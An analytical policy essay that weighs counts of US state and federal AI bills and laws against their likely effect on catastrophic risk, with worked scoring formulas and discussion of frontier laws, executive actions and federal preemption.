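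Illinois's SB 315 and California's two laws on AI auditors have since added to the total. Further laws must have followed, because in 2025 states had enacted 121 AI laws by 1 July and 159 by the end of the year. If 2026 follows the same pattern, the year's total will be about 143. SB 315 would be the only new full frontier law among them, or 0.7%.

Legislative effort went instead to subjects such as companion chatbots, on which state lawmakers introduced more than 100 bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July. In the narrow IAPP tracker, however, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are two of only a handful of signed laws. Frontier laws can therefore be about 1% of AI law or a large part of it, depending on which other laws are counted, while the number of frontier laws varies much less.

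The debate over the patchwork of state laws may have affected this share. President Trump's order told officials to leave child safety and data centre infrastructure out of their plans for preemption, and in 2026 states passed many laws on both subjects. Brennen thinks the order may have encouraged this, although he expects both would have received a lot of attention anyway. The number of AI laws by midyear was only 10% lower than in 2025, so if the order did discourage frontier laws, the effect would hardly show in the total.

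The number of states that had enacted an AI law by July fell further, from 39 to 29, and Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have contributed. A simpler explanation for part of the fall is that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, which all enacted AI laws in 2025, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. This could account for four of the ten missing states.

### Breadth and depth in federal documents

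All the figures so far depend on assigning each bill one or more subjects, which would miss a risk that a bill deals with in a single paragraph. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, looked for such passages in 684 federal documents from the AGORA archive. The documents include bills, statutes, regulations and executive orders, all with their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

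The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score every document on 24 kinds of AI risk. They had first compared several models with human experts on six documents. The scale has three levels:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The document does not mention the risk |
| 2 | A brief mention, at most a few sentences, with no specific measures |
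| 3 | Explicit measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph |

Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that score 2 or 3 on a risk. Depth is the share of those documents that score 3. The breadth percentages in the table below are the published counts divided by 684.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detail | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
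| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

More federal documents mention catastrophic misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm) than discrimination, and mass harm ranks third among the 24 risks for depth of coverage. Loss of control gets much less attention. Only ten documents, or 1.5% of the total, describe detailed measures against an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Only one discusses interacting agents in detail, which is striking given the AI hacking incidents of 2026, though these all came after the period the study covers.

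The three categories closest to catastrophic risk have 98 detailed treatments in total (48 + 40 + 10). A document can score 3 on more than one risk, so the number of separate documents is between 48 and 98, or 7% to 14% of all documents. That share is many times higher than among state bills, where it is about 1%.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. A long defence bill with one paragraph on AI-assisted cyberattacks can score a 3, while Gluck and colleagues would count only bills about frontier models. About 61% of the federal documents mention national security, which states mostly leave to the federal government. AGORA can also treat one section of a bill as a separate document, so the units differ too.

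A document can score 3 without legally requiring anyone to do anything. The 684 documents include both proposals and enacted laws, and the published counts for each risk do not separate them. For this reason, Hung and colleagues describe their results as a measure of documentary attention. A detailed bill that died in committee counts the same as a statute, so the 48 documents on mass harm could contain many binding rules or very few.

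An enacted "AI document" can have very little to do with catastrophic risk. One example is a section of a flood-monitoring act about a research fellowship in hydrology, which names AI as a possible research priority. It took 664 days to pass. Another example provides AI training for government purchasing staff. These two examples are not evidence of what share of enacted documents concerns catastrophic risk.

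The study could also understate how much existing law covers these risks. AGORA usually leaves out laws that apply to everyone, and it is already a crime to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, with or without AI. These general laws address misuse more than loss of control, because they assume someone intended the harm. Hung and colleagues warn that thin coverage in AI documents does not prove that a risk is badly governed.

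### The shares side by side

The table brings together the main results. Each row has its own sample unless it continues the row above.

| Step | Share | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State bills that concern AI | 0.4% | 1,065 AI bills in 2025, against nearly 250,000 bills the year before |
| "AI bills" that are really about AI | About 60% | Adler, state bills in 2025 |
| Those that also set specific requirements for developers | About 10% of the previous row | Adler, same bills |
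| AI bills with obligations for industry | 30.1% | 295 of 980 bills on the NCSL's list |
| Industry-focused bills on frontier or foundation models | 3.3% | 7 of 210 bills, Gluck and colleagues |
| AI bills that became law | 12.0% | 136 of 1,136 bills, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) |
| Those that directly regulate AI companies | 19.1% of the previous row | 26 of the same 136 laws, Hayden |
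| AI laws that set duties on catastrophic risk for frontier developers | 1.3% | 2 of 159 laws in 2025, NYU's count |
| Federal documents with detail on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 7.0% | 48 of 684, Hung and colleagues |
| Federal documents with detail on dangerous capabilities | 5.8% | 40 of the same 684 |
| Federal documents with detail on AI pursuing its own goals | 1.5% | 10 of the same 684 |

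Only two pairs of rows can sensibly be multiplied. Adler's 60% and 10% imply that about 6% of the supposed AI bills set specific requirements for developers. MultiState's 12.0% and 19.1% imply that 2.3% of AI bills became laws that directly regulate AI companies.

Multiplying percentages from different samples gives wrong answers. Gluck and colleagues chose their 210 bills for industry relevance, so applying the 30.1% with industry obligations to the 3.3% of them on frontier models would discount for industry relevance twice. Applying MultiState's average passage rate of 12% to the seven frontier bills of 2025 would predict fewer than one new law, but at least two passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Seven bills are still far too few to show that frontier bills generally pass more often than others.

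## Combining the weights and testing the claim of overstatement

### A formula for bills and a formula for laws

A bill can matter by passing, or by influencing something else after it fails. If p is its chance of passing, its expected consequence is

E = p × S + (1 − p) × I

Here S is the bill's effect if it becomes law and I is its influence if it doesn't. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing, with S = 2 and I = 0.1. Its score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29. Almost a third of that comes from the chance that it fails and other lawmakers borrow from it.

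Once a bill is law, p is 1 and only S is left:

S = coverage × stringency × implementation × years in force

Coverage is the share of catastrophic risk that comes from companies the law applies to. It is now separate from stringency, which still runs from 0 to 1. Implementation is the share of a law's demands that companies meet only because of the law. This was c in the earlier year-by-year formula, but here it stays constant. This formula also leaves out effects before the start date. The highest possible score over ten years is 10.

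The factors multiply because each one limits what the others can do. A strict law that nobody enforces should score close to zero, and so should a well-enforced law that applies to the wrong companies. As with the parts of stringency, though, an exact zero is often too harsh. One solution is to give implementation a floor:

implementation = f + (1 − f) × e

where e is the quality of enforcement, from 0 to 1, and f is the share of the demands that companies would meet simply because the law exists. If f is 0.2, a law with no enforcement at all keeps a fifth of its weight. The floor should probably be higher for duties that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety framework, than for reporting incidents that only the company knows about.

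Multiplying the factors also compounds errors. A researcher who overestimates each of the four factors by 50% ends up with a score about five times too high, because 1.5⁴ is roughly 5.

### Sharing credit without counting it twice

If a bill and its successor together change what companies do, their combined credit should equal that change. Under the invented numbers used earlier, California's vetoed SB 1047 gets about a fifth of the weight of its successor, SB 53, so SB 53 should keep the other four fifths.

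A bill can also influence later bills by showing legislators what to leave out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that three frontier AI bills that followed SB 1047 focused on transparency, partly in response to the controversy over it, and that all three dropped its liability for developers. SB 1047 may therefore deserve some credit for the existence of these bills, but also some blame for how modest they were.

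Federal bills are especially easy to double count. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft included text from several earlier bills, such as the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) found that some of the draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53.

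The sponsors then split up the draft. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, and its safety rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined into a single bill for a floor vote in December. A raw count could therefore go from one draft to twelve bills and back to one, with very little change in content.

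Event trackers can also split one bill's introduction into several entries. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) records the introduction of the FRONTIER Act under rules on AI authorities. A second entry records the same event as a testing requirement, and a third records it as cybersecurity regulation. The three entries should share one weight.

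### Seven signals under three sets of weights

The scores in this example cover 2026 through 2035. They are illustrations, and most of the numbers behind them are guesses.

| Law | Coverage | Stringency | Implementation | Years | Effect (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.72 |
| New York RAISE Act | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.86 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 | 1.15 |
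| EU rules for systemic-risk models | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.89 |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8 | 1.73 |

The EU gets slightly more coverage because its compute threshold is lower. Illinois gets eight years because its main duties start in 2028. Implementation is 0.3 for every law because almost no public evidence distinguishes one law's enforcement from another's.

The FRONTIER Act has the highest stringency because it would require things that no state does. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have these main parts:

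- Large frontier developers would need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit.
- Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.
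- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time under a final order.
- Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, and violations of a suspension order up to $10 million a day.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill going to committee on 23 July. Only about 3% of bills in Congress become law under their own names, but this one has sponsors from both parties, so the example uses a 10% chance. With a consequence of 1.73 if it becomes law and an influence of 0.05 if it fails, its expected consequence is 0.1 × 1.73 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.22.

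The floor speech is Senator Sanders's December 2026 speech in favour of banning superintelligence. Even if the ban were worth the maximum of 10, a speech that raised its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 0.01.

The stage weights come from the earlier example of a chamber with 1,000 bills, in which a law earned about 74 times as much credit as an introduced bill.

| Signal | Equal weights | Stage weights | Expected consequence |
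| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's floor speech | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| FRONTIER Act, not passed | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | 1 | 24 | 0.14 |
| California SB 53 | 1 | 74 | 0.58 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 | 74 | 0.86 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 | 74 | 1.15 |
| EU rules | 1 | 74 | 1.89 |

Stage weights put the laws well above everything else but give every law the same weight. They also place SB 1047 far ahead of the FRONTIER Act because it got further, although SB 1047 can no longer become law and the FRONTIER Act could still pass.

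Simpler formulas can give worse results. The website AI Policy Tracker (2026) ranks states by giving them three points for each enacted law and one for each pending bill, and subtracting one for each veto, before some adjustments. At that rate, 1,500 pending bills count as much as 500 enacted laws. California would also lose a point for the veto of SB 1047, even though that bill probably helped to produce SB 53.

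The expected-consequence scores can rank signals, but adding them would be a mistake because a developer can often use the same work to comply with several laws. If meeting the strictest law meant meeting all of them, the four laws together would score 1.89, the same as the EU rules alone. If nothing overlapped, they would score about 4.6. Their combined score is therefore between one and about two and a half times that of the EU rules.

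### Changing the invented numbers

Each of the last four columns changes one assumption. In the second, EU implementation falls to 0.1. In the third, Congress blocks all three state laws from the start of 2028 without replacing them. In the fourth, a third of the credit for the New York and Illinois laws moves to SB 53, their template. In the fifth, the FRONTIER Act has only the usual 3% chance of passing.

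| Signal | Base case | Weak EU enforcement | State laws blocked | Credit for copying | Lower chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor speech | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| FRONTIER Act | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| SB 1047 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| SB 53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| RAISE Act | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| SB 315 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.15 |
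| EU rules | 1.89 | 0.63 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Four signals stay in the same order throughout: the EU rules, SB 53, SB 1047, then the speech. Some of this order is built in, because SB 1047 can't overtake SB 53 unless it deserves more than half the credit for SB 53. The EU rules' lead over SB 53 disappears if their implementation value falls to 0.09.

The order of the three state laws is much less certain. SB 315 ranks first among them in the base case, but it falls below a floor speech if Congress blocks it just as its main duties begin. SB 53 ranks first if it is credited for being copied. The order of the FRONTIER Act and SB 1047 also reverses when the chance of passing changes. A researcher could therefore defend the claim that SB 53 matters more than SB 1047, but would need much better evidence to say which state law matters most.

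### The overstatement argument

The argument that raw counts overstate the governance of catastrophic risk has three premises:

1. Most of the AI bills in the count concern other harms.
2. Most of the bills fail.
3. Many of the laws that pass bind companies only weakly.

The count therefore overstates the amount of governance. Steven Adler makes a similar point about AI regulation in general in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, writing that quoting the number of bills "is always going to overstate the amount of regulation".

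The first two premises are well supported. Only about 1% of state AI bills in 2025 concerned catastrophic risk, and at least four in five AI bills fail. The third premise has less evidence behind it because the frontier laws are so new, but Bullock gives a good example. The AI company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way to use SB 53 to make xAI match the detail its competitors usually provide.

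The claim of overstatement still doesn't quite follow, because it depends on how much people think each bill matters. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and two frontier laws came out of that year. Someone who treated each bill as a hundredth of a frontier law would expect about twelve such laws, six times too many. To avoid overestimating, they would have to treat each bill as about one six-hundredth of a frontier law, which hardly anyone who hears "1,200 AI bills" does.

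This version of the argument works without the third premise, because the first two already create a huge gap between bills and frontier laws. The third premise matters more when someone counts only enacted laws, because the second premise then no longer applies.

### Steady inflation

A count that always overstates the amount of governance by the same factor still gives the right trend. If the count doubles, the true amount has doubled too.

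For frontier laws, k has not been steady. In 2024, states introduced 634 AI bills and enacted no frontier law. In 2025 there were 604 bills for each frontier law, and in 2026 there were more than 1,500 bills and one full frontier law, SB 315. But there are so few frontier laws that a single decision can change the pattern. If Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047, the ratio for 2024 would have been 634, close to the ratio for 2025.

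Even a constant k would be a problem for judging neglectedness. Under the 1/G rule, overstating existing governance by a factor of 600 makes additional work look 600 times less valuable. A funder could ignore this only if bill counts overstated governance of competing problems by about the same factor, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

### One law for many companies

Counting laws can also understate governance. Only three of the 50 states (6%) have enacted a full frontier law, but California's SB 53 alone reaches nearly all the leading American developers, because they offer their models throughout the country. In the worked example, coverage is already 0.8 with SB 53, and adding the New York and Illinois laws doesn't raise it.

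State rankings have the same problem. California and Illinois had the most active AI bills in the summer of 2025 but ranked 12th and 34th in bills signed into law, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Both have since passed frontier AI laws, while many states with more signed AI laws have not.

This is a strong objection to using a low count of laws as evidence that few companies are under any rules. It does less to show that the rules are adequate, because a law can apply to every developer and still require very little.

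Even the strictest state law may be hard to carry out. Under Illinois's SB 315, companies will pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing them as little trouble as possible. He considers the audit provisions well designed but doubts that the state has the capacity to supervise the audits.

Counting all AI bills can therefore greatly overstate the extent of catastrophic-risk governance, and counting only frontier laws understates how many developers face some rule.

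### Governance outside legislation

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export control powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced AI models, because it was worried about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic responded by disabling the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it only to a small group of vetted partners.

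No legislature voted on either decision, so neither would appear in a count of bills or laws. But both directly restricted access to frontier models, and none of the three state frontier laws lets a state do that because it considers a model too dangerous.

The formula gives the June order a surprisingly low score. If the order covered a quarter of the risk, with full stringency and implementation, and lasted one month, it scores 0.25 × 1 × 1 × 1/12, or about 0.02, only twice the score of the floor speech. The low score is partly right, because a month-long restriction can't do much about risks over ten years. But it leaves out what other companies learned from the order. OpenAI may have been willing to wait partly because it saw what had happened to Anthropic, and a fair score would include some of that delay.

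Government testing also happens largely outside legislation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release. The department removed the details from its website within days, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, although it continued to test models internally.

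Outsiders cannot count some of this activity. For example, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

General law can matter too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating several leading AI companies in 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that it will compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Voluntary promises such as the White House accord may also gain some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that they can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign.

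All of this weakens the overstatement argument when it is applied to governance in general. Someone who uses the number of bills to roughly estimate how much the government constrains AI companies counts many irrelevant bills but also leaves out some very strong constraints. These errors partly cancel, and nobody has measured either well enough to know which is larger.

Despite this objection, the number of bills is still a poor measure, because it did not indicate whether the government would take Anthropic's models offline. Adding a count of executive orders wouldn't help much, because the order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" would count the same as one that restricted a model. Executive action is also easy to reverse. Bullock criticises the June order as an improvised response that gave Anthropic no due process, and argues that Congress should create a proper legal framework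 instead.

### Federal preemption and negative weights

A raw count adds one even for a bill that would remove governance. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI. The provision was only about 450 words long, according to Tuquero (2025). A Senate committee proposed enforcing it by withholding broadband grants from states that kept regulating AI.

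The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. In the worked example, the three state frontier laws together would be worth 1.32 if the strictest one in force each year sets the standard. A complete moratorium would therefore have a weight of about −1.32. If the moratorium had a 50% chance of becoming law just before the vote, removing it was worth +0.66, slightly more than SB 53's 0.58. The true figure could be much lower, because some states might have given up the broadband money and kept their laws.

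A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains.

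The president can't repeal a state law, so the order's weight depends on court rulings and on how much it discourages legislators. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's original AI Act as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. But Colorado replaced that act before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

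Utah gives clearer evidence of discouragement. Its HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

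A raw count of bills adds one for HB 286 and nothing for the letter that helped stop it. The letter should have a negative weight, but probably a small one, because a Utah law with similar duties would have added little to the effect of California's law.

The latest federal bills are harder to score because they add and remove governance at once. The Great American AI Act would have required audits every six months and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed, but judges it net-negative as written.

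Bullock's main reason is the breadth of the preemption. He expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states impose. A rule about chatbots might likewise be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock is even more worried about the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, which no count of existing laws would include.

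The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors wanted a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. According to Trahan's summary, the clause targets laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but it bars only "new" obligations, so it is unclear whether it covers existing ones.

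If the act did replace those laws, its weight could be positive or negative. In the worked example, stringency times implementation is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for Illinois and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the federal act. The two would be equal if federal implementation were 0.2, since 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Above 0.2 the country would gain, and below it the country would have less governance than before, even though the federal law is stricter.

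There are good arguments on both sides of that threshold. The federal government has far more capacity than any state to write and enforce technical rules, as Bullock emphasises in discussing the earlier draft. But the Commerce Department would be in charge, and he notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Federal officials would also be able to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own suspension orders. This would give companies more legal protection, but it would stop officials from improvising orders in an emergency the drafters hadn't foreseen.

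In November 2026 Trahan proposed changing the clause to floor preemption, in which the federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. The change would remove most of the risk that the act weakens existing rules, though someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This one clause could therefore decide whether the bill's weight is positive or negative, although a raw count would include it as one bill either way.

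### The case for raw counts

Raw counts are easy to reproduce and don't depend on the counter's opinion of a bill's merits. The worked example needed more than twenty invented numbers, and a different researcher could choose others without making an obvious mistake. Someone who thinks SB 53 slows down useful research without preventing disasters might even give it a negative weight. Matt Schruers, who leads the tech trade group CCIA, and Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, disagree about whether federal law should override state AI rules. They would probably also disagree about how much weight to give the FRONTIER Act, but they could agree to count it as one bill.

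Opponents in a debate can therefore start from similar counts. CCIA, which wants a national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Hayden used nearly the same figures, 1,136 bills and 136 laws, to argue that the patchwork is smaller than it looks. Weighted scores from the two sides would probably differ more, and readers would find it hard to tell how much of the difference came from evidence and how much from politics.

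A researcher can also choose weights that guarantee a conclusion. Someone who believes catastrophic risk is neglected could give every frontier law low scores for stringency and implementation, multiply the scores, and report that almost no governance exists. With raw counts, the same person could still choose which bills to include, but anyone with the list could challenge each choice.

Counts of bills and laws are less reproducible than they sound, because trackers disagree about which ones to include. Others can reproduce a count only if the counter publishes the list and the rules for choosing it. Legislators can also inflate a count by splitting one proposal into twelve bills. But someone who distrusts a published list can merge those bills and recount in an afternoon, while checking a set of weights means arguing about the weight of every law on it.
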